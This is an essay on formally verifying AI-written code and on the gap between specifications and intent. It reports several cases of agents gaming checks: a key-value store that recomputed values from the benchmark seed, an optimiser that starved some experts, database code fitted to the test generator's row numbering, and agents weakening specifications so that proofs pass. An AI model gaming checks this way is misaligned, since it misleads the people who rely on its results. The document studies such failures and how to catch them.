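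A theorem like this lets an agent optimise the code without risking correctness. The equation does not specify how compression works, so an agent can, for example, replace a slow search for repeated text with a faster one. It then repairs the proof, and if Lean accepts the result, compressing and then decompressing any input still returns it unchanged. A benchmark measures whether the new version is faster. Optimising with example tests alone is much riskier, because a faster version may behave differently on inputs that no test reaches, as many of the changes in *Merged, Not Measured* did.

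The benchmark also has to measure output size, because a program that left the data unchanged in both directions would satisfy the equation and run very fast without compressing anything.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes using a Claude agent to look for bugs in lean-zip, which contains code verified in Lean. The agent received the code without its proofs and documentation, so that it would not give up after learning that the code was verified. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of nearly 106 million runs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs in code the proofs did not cover.

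One bug was in lean-zip's archive reader, which no theorem covered. The reader used the file size stated in a ZIP file's header without checking it. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. On a 64-bit computer, this sum wraps around to zero at 2^64, so a request for 2^64 − 1 bytes reserved only 23. The program could then write past the end of the reserved space. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 at the time. No proof about lean-zip could have ruled it out, because those proofs assume the runtime is correct.

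Most existing software is not written in Lean, but agents can write a Lean copy of a program and prove theorems about the copy. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 do this for CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. The agent copies a function into Lean line by line, then compares the copy with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before attempting any proofs. A second agent has to approve the result. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of CPython.

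The work led to 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs could let ordinary Python code crash Python or corrupt its memory. But the theorems are about copies of the original C code, and only testing checks that the copies match it. If a copy behaves differently on an untested input, a theorem proved about the copy may not hold for CPython.

This approach is therefore better established as a way to find bugs than as a guarantee of correctness. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make the same point about a similar effort by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had a model formalise one of the company's software packages, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, welcome this but say it does not settle whether the package is correct.

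### The economics of proof

Formal verification used to be too expensive for nearly all software. The classic example is seL4, a verified operating-system kernel that took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the seL4 proof at 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C. Verification therefore took about half a working day of expert effort per line of C.

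Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would change this in two ways. First, it would make proofs much cheaper, because models can write them and a checker rejects the invalid ones. A model's mistakes then waste time but do not lead anyone to accept a false proof. Second, it would increase demand for proofs, because people have more code to review as models write more of it. Kleppmann would rather have the AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

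A year later, much of this has happened. Keles (2026) writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that AI has made formal verification mainstream, though verified systems can still have bugs. The Anthropic project covered 123 libraries in a few weeks, whereas verifying seL4 took twenty person-years. However, seL4's proof shows that the kernel behaves as specified, which is a much stronger result than showing that a program does not crash.

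Making proofs easier reduces only part of the work of verifying a program. If proving takes 90% of that work and writing the specification takes the other 10%, automating the proofs would reduce the total at most tenfold. Tolmach and Klaus say that the bottleneck has already moved to specifications and models of the software.

Proofs by agents also cost money, and Lim and colleagues list token use among the costs that still need to fall. The software consultancy Tweag (2026) notes that until recently most project teams had decided they could not recoup the cost of formal methods. Forgoing them may still be the right decision for a program whose failures are cheap and easy to fix.

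Concurrency, where several parts of a program run at the same time, makes proofs harder because the parts' steps can interleave in many orders. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. The Anthropic project avoided this problem by modelling only one thread. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) describes a Rocq proof, written mostly by agents, about a processor design with any number of cores. The cores can execute instructions out of order, and the proof compares them with a simpler model that executes instructions in order. The researchers planned the work and reviewed about 500 lines of definitions. The agents also found a mistake in the researchers' specification and proposed the right correction. This shows that agents can help prove properties of concurrent systems, at least when experts supply a precise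 model of the system.

Nobody can write a formal specification for a user interface that is pleasant or easy to understand, so people still have to judge the design. A proof can cover some of the logic behind the interface, such as a rule that "undo" always restores the previous version of a document, but for many applications that logic is a small part of the work.

Changing requirements may be the hardest objection to answer. When a requirement changes, someone has to revise the specification, and the old proof may no longer hold. Proofs about compiled code break especially easily, since a small edit or a new compiler version can change the machine code. Agents make these repairs easier, but Vero shows that they still struggle when one change affects proofs in many files, and a person still has to decide what the new requirement is. Proofs are therefore most likely to be worth the effort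 where the requirement is short and stable and mistakes have serious consequences. Compression is a good example, because the rule that decompression must restore the original data stays the same when the code changes. A shopping site that changes its discount rules every week might need to revise its specification almost as often as its code.

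## Whether the specification says what was meant

A proof shows that a program meets its formal specification, but not that the specification describes what anyone wanted. Suppose the only postcondition of `Largest` is that no element of the list exceeds the result, and the loop no longer has the invariant that `best` is in the list. Dafny then accepts the faulty version that starts from 0. For [-2, -1] it returns 0, which satisfies the postcondition because neither element exceeds 0. Dafny rejects the same code if the contract also has the postcondition that the result must be in the list.

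| Postconditions | Answers allowed for [-2, -1] | Code that starts from 0 | Code that returns the first element |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any integer | Accepted | Accepted |
| No element exceeds the result | -1 or anything larger | Accepted | Rejected |
| The result is in the list | -2 or -1 | Rejected | Accepted |
| Both | -1 | Rejected | Rejected |

A specification is vacuous if some wrong programs satisfy it, even if it rejects many others. Every contract in the table except the last is vacuous by this definition, although only one is empty.

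A precondition that no input satisfies has the same effect, because the postconditions never apply and every program verifies. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from mathematics, in which a model had to translate into Lean the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. (The right value is 9 × 5 = 45.) The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false claim became provable.

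Models also write vacuous specifications for ordinary programs. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) had seven open models write Dafny code and specifications for 11 contest problems, then ran the verified programs on tests from uDebug, a site where competitive programmers share test cases. Several specifications were so weak that a program could satisfy them by returning a constant. The sample is small, and the paper does not report how many such cases there were.

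### An audit of verified programs

Vempaty and colleagues, whose HumanEval results appeared in the section on example tests, tried to measure how much a verifier's acceptance rate leaves out. They ask separately whether the verifier accepts a program, whether the program's postconditions refer to a separate specification, and whether that specification matches the requirement.

They first reproduced a Dafny-to-Python pipeline that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula published in 2025. The earlier HumanEval results came from this reproduction, which also covered two other benchmarks.

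| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | About 11% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition that refers to the separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The likely cause is the example in the pipeline's prompt, which shows a method with no postcondition, followed by a main program full of `expect` statements. Dafny assumes that an `expect` condition is true during verification and checks it only when the program runs. For 94.7% of the accepted HumanEval programs, Dafny therefore proved properties such as termination and the absence of illegal operations, but the programs contained no statement about the answer for it to prove. Vempaty and colleagues do not consider this a defect in the pipeline, which works as its designers described. The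 99.1% figure does not, however, measure correctness.

The 1.9% figure is the share of programs that passed a syntactic test, which requires at least one postcondition to use a predicate or function defined in the separate specification file. The correct contract for `Largest` would fail this test because its two postconditions state the requirement directly, without using any such definition. A program would also pass if its postcondition used a predicate defined simply as `true`. The test therefore does not show that the other 98.1% of programs had empty specifications. The share with no postcondition at all is better evidence, since it means that at most 5.3% could have had a meaningful one.

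On HumanEval, programs with a postcondition passed the ordinary tests less often than programs without one (80.2% against 94.2%). The model chose when to write postconditions and may have done so more often on harder problems. The comparison does not control for difficulty, so it does not show that writing postconditions makes code worse.

The second part of the audit uses VCG, a pipeline that Vempaty and colleagues built. Seven agents divide a problem into components, write specifications and code in Dafny, prove them and translate the result. VCG accepts a component as verified only if it passes the syntactic test. The team ran VCG on two Rust benchmarks, MBPP-Rust, released with their paper, and the LeetCode problems in *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026). *VeriContest* contains contest problems with formal specifications in Verus. The team counted a program as fully verified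 if every component had a proof.

Of the fully verified programs, 124 of 1,080 (11.48%) for MBPP-Rust and 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) for VeriContest failed held-out tests. These failures could come from a specification that doesn't match the requirement, or from a mistake in the translation from Dafny to Rust, in the code that connects the program to the tests, or in the tests themselves. Some programs may also have run out of time or memory. The totals do not separate these causes, and all the main results come from one model. Vempaty and colleagues also compare VCG favourably with published results for other systems, but note that the budgets and repair procedures differed. Their interest in the pipeline is a reason for caution about that comparison, but less so about the failure rates, which count against it.

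Of the 1,316 fully verified VeriContest programs that passed the tests, only 535 (40.7%) also passed VeriContest's checks on the specification. Those checks cover preconditions as well as postconditions, so not every failure means a weak postcondition. Still, many of the programs that failed these checks may be correct but have proofs that guarantee less than a reader would assume. If an agent later introduced a bug into such a program, the program might still verify.

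### Running a specification on right and wrong answers

VeriContest's check on postconditions, Post2Exe, applies the idea of mutation testing to specifications:

1. Run a correct solution on many generated inputs and record the answers.
2. Collect wrong answers for the same inputs by running flawed versions of the solution, some written by a model and some made by automatic changes to the code. If there are too few, alter the right answers directly.
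3. Translate the postcondition into an ordinary function that takes an input and an answer and returns true or false.
4. Run this function on every pair. It should return true for the right answers and false for the wrong ones.

The contract for `Largest` that requires only an upper bound would accept 0 as the answer for [-2, -1], although the correct answer is -1. Checking the postcondition on that input and answer would therefore show that the contract is too weak.

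Xie and colleagues checked specifications against generated answers, with an average of 246 right answers and 2,255 wrong ones per problem. The check found 60 incomplete postconditions among 1,006 problems, even though experts had already reviewed the specifications by hand. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or -1 for both if the number is missing. Its postcondition accepted [-9, -8] because it didn't require each position to be either -1 or non-negative. People reading a specification rarely think of such a strange answer, but random changes to outputs easily produce one.

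Post2Exe could translate 85% of the postconditions. People reviewed the rest, which included statements about unlimited ranges of values that a program can't check one by one. The method also misses any weakness that none of the wrong answers exposes. Its biggest limitation in a coding loop is that it needs known right answers. VeriContest has solutions that an online judge has accepted, but an agent writing a new function may have only a few examples from the user.

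Tests can also judge a specification without running anything. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* uses the rule that a caller in Dafny can rely only on a method's contract:

```dafny
method TestLargest() {
  var m := Largest([-2, -1]);
  assert m == -1;
}
```

If the contract requires only an upper bound, `m` could be 0 or 50, so Dafny can't prove the assertion even though the code might be correct. With both postconditions, -1 is the only possible answer, and Dafny can prove the assertion, although it may need a hint.

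In the study, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 wrote contracts and proofs for 110 small programs. For 106 of them, the generated contract was logically equivalent to an expert's. The researchers examined 165 failed attempts by Claude and found seven in which the code verified but the tests revealed a weak or missing postcondition.

A specification can also be too strong. One program in the study searches a list for a value and may return any position where it occurs. A model added a postcondition requiring the first such position. The code and the ordinary tests satisfied this, but it would reject a correct program that searched from the end. To catch such cases, the researchers added assertions that Dafny should fail to prove. When searching for 3 in [3, 2, 1, 3], for example, Dafny should not prove that the answer is 0, because the last position is also allowed. With feedback from such assertions,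 Claude corrected all four contracts that differed from the experts' versions. The method depends on people choosing revealing examples, and the programs were small.

### Comparing a specification with a reference

If a trusted specification exists, a program can compare the generated one with it on every input instead of a sample. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, did this for 189 programming tasks in Lean. Let P(x) mean that x is a legal input, Q(x, y) that the reference specification allows the answer y, and G(x, y) that the generated one does. For every x and y, two statements should be true:

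if P(x) and G(x, y), then Q(x, y)

if P(x) and Q(x, y), then G(x, y).

A postcondition is too weak if it allows a wrong answer and too strong if it forbids a right one. VERINA uses "soundness" for allowing no wrong answers and "completeness" for forbidding no right ones. VeriContest uses the two words the other way round, so it is safer to describe specifications as too weak or too strong.

VERINA checks preconditions in a similar way. One task is to remove the element at position k from an array. Positions start from 0, so k must be less than the array's length. A precondition requiring k to be less than the length minus one would exclude the last element, while one requiring k to be less than the length plus one would allow a position past the end.

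The evaluator first tries to prove each statement. If it can't, it tests the statement on right and wrong cases. A counterexample disproves it, but if the tests pass without a proof, the verdict is only "might hold". If a statement is too complicated to test, the verdict is "unknown". For 52.3% of tasks, OpenAI's o3, the best general model in the study, wrote a specification that was neither too weak nor too strong.

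This comparison is useful for grading models, but it can't help much with new software, because anyone who had a correct specification would not need a model to write one. The weaker verdicts are also based on few tests, with a median of five right cases and twelve wrong ones per task.

Results on the VeriContest benchmark show that writing proofs has quickly become easier for models relative to writing specifications. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.51% of the problems in one attempt, a correct specification for 57.16%, and a valid proof for only 13.82%. By October 2026, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported proofs for all 1,007 problems then in the benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote them in about 35 hours for $1,792. Unlike GPT-5.5, it could revise each proof after seeing errors, and it worked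 in Lean instead of Verus.

The specifications came from the benchmark, so Claude did not have to work out what each program should do. Translating them into another verifier's notation still needed careful checking. VeriContest's tests could validate 658 of the 1,007 translations. For the rest, Serbanuta and colleagues relied on reviews by an agent, which covered only a sample of some groups and found no wrong or weakened specifications. Their company, Asymptotic, verifies code for customers, and they say they don't yet know how much of the result carries over to that work, where someone has to write the specification from scratch.

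### Cross-checking code, description and specification

A new program has no reference specification, but it usually has a description in ordinary language as well as code. Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *Clover*, check whether the description, the code and the contract agree. If they do not, at least one of them is wrong. Clover accepts a program only if it passes six checks:

- Dafny proves that the code satisfies the contract.
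- A model writes new code from the contract alone, and this code gives the same answers as the original on a set of test inputs.
- A model writes a new contract from the description, and Dafny proves it equivalent to the original.
- A model writes new code from the description, and this code also gives the same answers as the original.
- A model writes a new description from the contract, and a separate call to the model finds that it means the same as the original.
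- A model writes a new description from the code, and the model compares it with the original in the same way.

Sun and colleagues tested Clover with GPT-4 on 60 textbook programs, including one that finds the largest element of an array. With up to ten tries at each check, Clover accepted 52 of the 60 correct programs (87%). They also made four faulty versions of each program, for example by weakening its contract so that the code still satisfied it. Dafny accepted all 240 faulty versions, and Clover rejected all of them.

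Altering specifications in this way also shows which checks are useful. When only the contract had been weakened, writing a new contract from the description exposed all 60 cases. Writing new code from the weakened contract exposed 26 on the first try, probably because a model can often guess the intended function from an incomplete contract. Most programmers, for instance, would return the largest element if given only an upper bound and the name "largest". Clover hides the function's name to make guessing harder. Allowing ten tries reduced the number exposed to 16, because a single successful guess is enough to pass the check.

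A team can test its own process the same way, by deleting one postcondition at a time. If someone removes "the result is in the list" and every test still passes and no reviewer objects, the process would not have caught its omission from the original specification.

Clover works only if the description and contract determine a single answer for each input. This excludes the list search that may return any matching position. Sun and colleagues also tried Clover on 50 programs from outside its own benchmark and found 17 out of scope, mostly because they used helper functions. Of the other 33, Clover accepted 24, all of which were correct, and rejected 9, of which 6 were wrong. A more basic limitation is that the code, description and contract can all share one misreading of the request, just as code and tests can, and then there is no inconsistency to detect.

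Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEquivBench*, replace most of these comparisons with one formal test. Ordinary verification shows that the code's answer satisfies the postconditions. Their equivalence score also requires that no other answer does. If f is the code, then for every legal input x and every answer y that satisfies the postconditions,

y = f(x).

To check whether the postconditions allow only the code's answer, a script introduces an arbitrary answer, assumes that it satisfies the postconditions, and has Dafny try to prove that it equals the code's answer. If the only postcondition for `Largest` is that the result is an upper bound, the proof fails, because for [5, 3, 7] the code returns 7 but 8 also satisfies the postcondition.

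The method needs no reference specification, and it found problems in published ones. In a set of 50 expert-written Dafny programs, Clover's developers had already identified several whose specifications were wrong. Using the equivalence score, they found nine more with an ambiguous specification or faulty code. Only 61% of Clover's own benchmark passed. The other 39% did not necessarily have weak specifications, because Dafny may fail to prove a true equivalence.

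A pass also doesn't show that the specification matches intent. Suppose an agent writes a specification that describes the faulty `Largest` exactly: no element exceeds the result, the result is at least 0, and it is either 0 or in the list. These conditions allow exactly one answer for each input, and the faulty code returns it. The code and specification should therefore receive a perfect equivalence score, even though the code returns 0 instead of -1 for [-2, -1]. The score also penalises specifications that deliberately allow several answers.

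Given four attempts at each of a set of new algorithmic problems, GPT-5 produced matching code and specifications for 2.65% of them, the highest rate among three models from 2025. Zeng and colleagues found that the matching pairs often solved a simplified version of the problem. Their full procedure therefore translates the specification back into ordinary language so that the user can compare it with the original request.

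### Keeping an approved specification intact

An agent that can edit a specification may weaken it to make a proof succeed. AxDafny therefore checks that the original contract is still there, but the agent could leave a postcondition unchanged and redefine a predicate it uses, such as `IsLargest`, as `true`. The model that reviews AxDafny's proofs checks for changes like this.

An agent could also add a precondition. If `Largest` accepted only lists containing at least one non-negative number, the faulty version would satisfy both postconditions with all the original lines still in place. On their contest benchmark, Breen and colleagues accept a solution only if it leaves the supplied specification, definitions and functions unmodified. The safest approach is to restore the approved contract from a clean copy before the final check, as Vero does.

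A locked specification can still be wrong. When Breen and colleagues translated 250 contest problems into Dafny, a model reviewing the specifications flagged 14 for changes in meaning. The researchers corrected these before using the benchmark, but the review could have missed others.

It can also leave out something that matters. The contest problems have time and memory limits, which the Dafny specifications do not include. Breen and colleagues compiled the verified programs into Python and ran them on the original tests:

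| Difficulty | Verified programs | Passed the tests | Too slow | Used too much memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75 | 32 | 39 | 4 |
| Medium | 52 | 6 | 44 | 2 |

None of the recorded failures was a wrong answer, which suggests that the specifications described the answers well. But 89 of the 127 verified programs would have failed the original contest problem. Some of the programs' slowness comes from Dafny's translation into Python, and the rest comes from agents choosing simple algorithms that are easier to verify. A coding loop can catch slow programs by running a speed test alongside the proof.

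### Asking people to approve behaviour

All of these checks depend on someone who knows what the program is for. Most people who know this can't read a formal specification, and even experts overlook missing clauses. Both groups may do better at judging concrete behaviour. If an agent has two candidate contracts for `Largest`, it can look for an input on which they allow different results, such as [-2, -1], and ask the user whether the answer should be -1 or 0.

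*Intent Formalization* (2026) argues for making users' intent explicit and checkable through formal specifications. It reports that working out a specification interactively significantly improved developers' correctness on benchmark problems. Real projects are harder, and the paper lists two open research problems. An agent could ask thousands of questions and has to choose the few worth a person's time. Developers also usually want to change existing software, and specifying a change is a separate problem from specifying a whole program.

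Questions based on disagreements also can't reveal a misunderstanding that every candidate contract shares.

GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype developed with Microsoft Research, builds this kind of questioning into team planning. PDD stands for proof-driven development. The process has five steps:

1. The team describes what it wants in plain language, such as "Only admin accounts get admin tokens."
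2. An agent reads the existing code, asks the questions that a careful reviewer would ask, and records the answers in a document called an intent artifact.
3. Two reviewers approve the document.
4. The agent turns the parts that can be formalised into Verus contracts and proves that the code meets them. Tests cover the rest, such as calls to an outside cryptography library.
5. A model looks for gaps between the approved intent and the result. Gaps in the code go back to the coding agent, and contradictions in the specification go back to the team as decisions.

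GitHub Next designed the process to avoid what it calls "vibe verification", in which a model writes its own specification and proves something too weak to matter. Moving human review to the requirements makes sense, since people can't delegate deciding what they want. But reviewers approve a description in ordinary language, while the proof is about a contract in Verus. PDD Kit doesn't require users to know formal methods, so they may depend on a model to find mismatches between the two. GitHub Next has published no measurements of how often these mismatches occur or whether the process saves time. A simple addition would be to show reviewers examples of inputs and outputs that the finished contract allows and forbids.

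### What the Agent SDK run established

The argument for skipping most of this work is that formalisation can be useful even when nobody reviews the specification. In Boris Cherny's run, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 translated the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, into Lean and sometimes into TLA+. The run produced 16 changes that fixed bugs, including race conditions, where the result depends on the timing of simultaneous operations.

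Tolmach and Klaus object only to treating the result as evidence that the remaining code is correct. As with the Lean copy of CPython, a proof about the model applies to the original program only if the two behave the same way. The theorem must also state what people want. In an unreviewed run, the same AI may have written the model, the theorem and the proof.

Finding a bug requires much less. If a bad translation suggests a bug that doesn't exist, a developer can discover this by running the original code, so the mistake may waste time but doesn't undermine the 16 fixes. But if the translation leaves out an error path, no proof about it will reveal a bug on that path. The outcome is the same as it would be for correct code, so the number of bugs found doesn't show how many remain.

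Tolmach and Klaus cite evidence that language models often translate inaccurately into formal languages. When researchers asked Claude for a TLA+ model of the Raft protocol as implemented in Etcd, a database for distributed systems, it returned essentially the model from the original Raft paper. That TLA+ model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading language models, such translations scored near 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the real system. In another study, an agent wrote graduate-level mathematical statements in Lean that compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful to the original only 60.5% of the time. A study of Verus specifications written by language models found the same kinds of error as VeriContest and VERINA did, and language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the errors.

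Their company, Runtime Verification, benefits if customers believe that specifications still need experts. But the distinction between finding bugs and showing correctness doesn't depend on that interest, and the `Largest` example is enough to demonstrate it. The translation figures are weaker support for their position, because translations should improve as models do and none of the figures comes from the Agent SDK run.

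They suggest two ways to connect a model to the code. The stronger option is a mechanical translator based on precise rules for the programming language, ideally with its own proof of correctness. An easier option is to compare the formal model with the original program on generated inputs, much as the CPython project did. This can expose a bad translation but not faults in the original program, because a faithful model reproduces them. Someone still has to decide whether the theorem describes the right behaviour. For a queue shared by several threads, for example, that person would have to choose whether to prove that it never corrupts memory, that it returns items in the order they arrived, or that no thread can block the others. A proof of one of these properties doesn't establish the other two.

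## Code that passes its checks and fails in use

A team can choose the right theorem, prove it and still release a program that fails its users. The proof holds only under the conditions the team wrote down. In use, the program can receive data or run on machines that those conditions don't cover, and users can want things that nobody recorded.

### What a proof can close

In the notation of the first section, a verifier E checks a program P against the recorded requirements R in an assumed environment M. Example tests check P against R on only some inputs, which leaves what Krentsel and colleagues call an evaluation gap. A sound proof closes that gap because it covers everything M allows.

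A proof takes R and M as given, so even a careful one does not reduce the requirement gap (between R and what people want) or the environment gap (between M and the real world).

Suppose an agent removes a program's locks to make it faster, and the test workload never triggers the resulting race condition. Krentsel and colleagues call this reward hacking, because the search selected the program for a higher score that came from violating intent. The agent need not be trying to deceive anyone. If it had simply overlooked a race condition that the tests also missed, that would be an ordinary mistake. A human programmer would probably use common sense about the program's purpose and reject the change. An agent can't be relied on to do so, and it can try far more versions against the same verifier, learning from each result what scores highly.

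Agents also introduce gaps by inventing parts of the environment, such as a nonexistent software package, or requirements nobody asked for, such as silently dropping duplicate refund requests. Running the code usually exposes the missing package at once, but code with the refund rule will pass its checks unless someone thought to test for it.

### A key-value store that kept no values

Krentsel and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values under keys and returns them on request. The agent's version passed every correctness test and handled about six times as many requests per second. However, the benchmark generated its values from a seed, a starting number that determines everything the generator produces. The agent's program kept the seed and recomputed each value on request, so it never stored the values the client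 supplied.

Let put(s, k, v) be the state of the store after a client saves value v under key k in state s, and let get(s, k) be the value that the store returns for k. The obvious requirement is

get(put(s, k, v), k) = v

for every s, k and v. Suppose the program throws v away. Saving "apple" and saving "pear" under the same key then leave the store in the same state, so it returns the same answer both times and is wrong at least once. No program that discards values can satisfy the formula. But suppose M contains only the benchmark's own values, so that each key has exactly one possible value. "Apple" and "pear" can no longer both occur under one key, and a program that recomputes the value satisfies the formula on every input it can receive. A proof would have rejected the shortcut in the first case and certified it in the second.

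Krentsel and colleagues find both gaps here. They admit that they had not thought to require the store to keep arbitrary client data. The benchmark's values were also predictable, unlike real ones. Unpredictable test values would have exposed this program, but the requirement would still have been missing. Even the formula above does not require the value to survive a crash, which most users expect.

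A single missing requirement can let faulty code pass its checks. In another of their cases, an optimiser had to balance the load in a mixture-of-experts model, which routes work among specialised parts called experts. It improved the balance score by sending no work to some experts. The test conditions were realistic, but nobody had required every expert to receive work.

### Whether anyone can certify the gaps closed

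Krentsel and colleagues claim that, in an open and changing world, nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed. For the requirement gap, they argue that people recognise bad behaviour more easily than they can state the rule against it, and often change their minds when they see a program run. A company may not realise that it wants human approval for large refunds until an agent processes its first four-figure one. People can't record a judgment on every possible situation, and a model trained to predict their judgments could match all the recorded ones and still differ from them on new cases.

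Reasoning within M, the model of the environment, cannot reveal what M leaves out, so it cannot rule out an environment gap. A more detailed M has the same limitation. Testing in the real world does not depend on M, but nobody can stage every large outage or security breach, and the world changes after the tests. For example, a program may run correctly on a graphics processor until a driver update leaves it with too little memory.

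This argument is convincing for a payment system or an operating system. But it is about whether anyone can certify that the gaps are closed, and it doesn't show how large the remaining gaps are. They may be too small to matter. The paper supports the argument with selected cases, which can't show how often such failures happen.

Krentsel and colleagues exclude some narrow tasks, for which the claim would be too strong. One is an 8-bit adder, a circuit that must output (x + y) mod 256. A test can try all 65,536 pairs of inputs, and the formula captures everything wanted from the circuit as long as nobody cares about speed, heat or power use. Another is checking a proof in a fixed formal system. Nothing outside that system affects whether the proof is valid, though someone may still have translated the original conjecture wrongly.

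The same reasoning applies to more ordinary code than these two examples suggest. The full contract for `Largest` allows exactly one answer for every non-empty list, and people are unlikely to change their minds about what "the largest number in the list" means. A round-trip theorem for a compression library is similar. Both claims cover only the answer, not running time or memory use, which still depend on the machine.

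Rewriting an existing program to run faster is an intermediate case. The old program's behavior settles many edge cases that nobody would think to list, which narrows the requirement gap, but it may also include bugs that the new version then has to reproduce. Digital hardware is similar. An instruction set defines precisely what a processor must do, but a proof that a design meets that definition doesn't cover manufacturing faults or secrets that leak through power consumption.

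### A verified database engine fitted to its benchmark

Database engines have to be correct and fast, and a proof usually covers only correctness. In *GenDB-V*, Lao and Trummer (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 5.5 write engines in Rust, specialised for particular data and queries, with machine-checked proofs in Verus that the answers are right. Most of the engines handle one query template, which is a query with blanks for values such as a date or a price.

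The agents had no say in what counted as correct. Lao and Trummer wrote a formal definition of a large part of SQL, the standard query language, and a fixed program turns each query into a theorem. For every valid database and every allowed value in the blanks, the engine must return a result that SQL permits. The agents could also design how the data is stored, subject to two more theorems:

- For every valid database D, the storage that the program builds from D represents D.
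- No storage represents two different databases.

Together, the two theorems rule out the key-value shortcut. If a program kept only a seed, it would build the same storage S from two databases with different contents. By the first theorem, S would represent both databases, which contradicts the second theorem.

The verified code, using storage designed for one database, was on average 22 to 61 times as fast as two established engines, DuckDB and Umbra, on two benchmarks. The title of the paper's first version, from early November 2026, was an instruction to database engineers to stop handcrafting their engines.

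Thomas Neumann, the researcher behind Umbra, replied within a week in Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026). On a small version of TPC-H, the main benchmark, the 22 queries read about 15 gigabytes. Neumann's test machine moves 54 gigabytes per second, so reading the data takes about 0.28 seconds. Umbra finishes in about 0.54 seconds, so an engine that reads the same data could be at most about twice as fast. A 22-fold speedup means that the program avoids most of the reading.

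It did so with structures prepared in advance for individual queries. One lists suppliers by account balance, the order one query needs, so that query takes 0.7 milliseconds even on a database ten times larger. Such queries weigh heavily in the headline figure because it is a geometric mean, which counts a query that takes a millisecond as much as one that takes a second. By total time with 32 threads, the code was about 12 times as fast as Umbra on TPC-H (0.84 seconds against 10.2).

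Lao and Trummer had also tested plain storage with no such preparation, where the gains were much smaller. Here Neumann found something worse. The agents had worked out how the benchmark's data generator numbers its rows and built that into the code. The generator uses only 8 of every 32 possible order numbers, so order k should be at row

8 × ⌊k/32⌋ + (k mod 32) − 1,

counting rows from zero. Order 33, for example, should be at row 8. The code jumps straight to that row instead of searching. It then checks that it has found the right order and, if it hasn't, falls back to a slow search. The answer is therefore always correct, as the proof requires, but it is fast only while the rows follow the generator's pattern. If someone deleted the first order, every later row would move up by one and every guess would miss.

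In a comment under Neumann's post, Lao agreed that these observations were correct. GenDB-V is meant for a customer who runs the same queries repeatedly on known data, so it is supposed to use knowledge of the workload. Lao considered a property fair to use if the storage creates it, or if the customer declares it and the system checks it. Accidents of the generator were not fair to use, and Lao promised to keep agents from using them. Neumann objected that the paper had presented the system as a replacement for existing engines, when it would always need one to fall back on. According to *The engine knew the row numbers* (2026), a post by an AI agent called Foma, Lao later conceded that the paper's title described a possible future as fact. The current version has a different title.

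It also has a new step in which an agent builds valid databases to make the finished code slow, then revises the code and its proof. Lao and Trummer tested the code from before and after this step on 29 other databases that no agent had seen. They counted a run as very slow if it took more than a second and more than ten times as long as the fastest system, or if it hit the time limit.

| System | Very slow runs, benchmark database (of 198) | Very slow runs, agents' attack databases (of 750) | Very slow runs, held-out databases (of 5,060) | Total time, held-out databases |
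|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuckDB | 47 | 45 | 26 | 4,018 s |
| Umbra | 9 | 21 | 22 | 3,443 s |
| GenDB-V before the new step | 0 | 595 | 1,215 | 13,827 s |
| GenDB-V after the new step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 141 s |

The earlier code's results support Neumann's warning: 24% of its runs on held-out data were very slow, although none were on the benchmark. The revised code fixed this and took only 8% longer on the benchmark database. It was still 2.2 times as fast as Umbra on average, which is consistent with Neumann's arithmetic.

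The last column exaggerates the revised code's lead, because five runs of a single query account for about 3,000 seconds of each established engine's total. Without them, the revised code would be about three times as fast as Umbra and seven times as fast as DuckDB. It was slower than Umbra when the rows were out of order. Lao and Trummer built the held-out databases themselves and used the same queries, so the test shows that the code works on new data but not that it works on new queries. They also verified a single engine for every query in the supported part of SQL, which is a better guide to performance on new queries. That engine was 1.2 to 1.8 times as fast as Umbra in total time on TPC-H, but the agents had tuned it for the benchmarks too.

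The current version still reports the 22-fold and 61-fold speedups, for storage designed around one unchanging database. The rules for that experiment banned stored query results and duplicate copies of the data, and Lao and Trummer's own audit found no violations. Even so, Neumann pointed out that benchmarks have produced this kind of result before. In 1999 the organisation behind TPC-H retired an earlier benchmark because vendors had prepared so much in advance that some query times had fallen almost to zero. A company that runs the same 22 queries on a fixed archive might see such gains, but most database users could not expect them.

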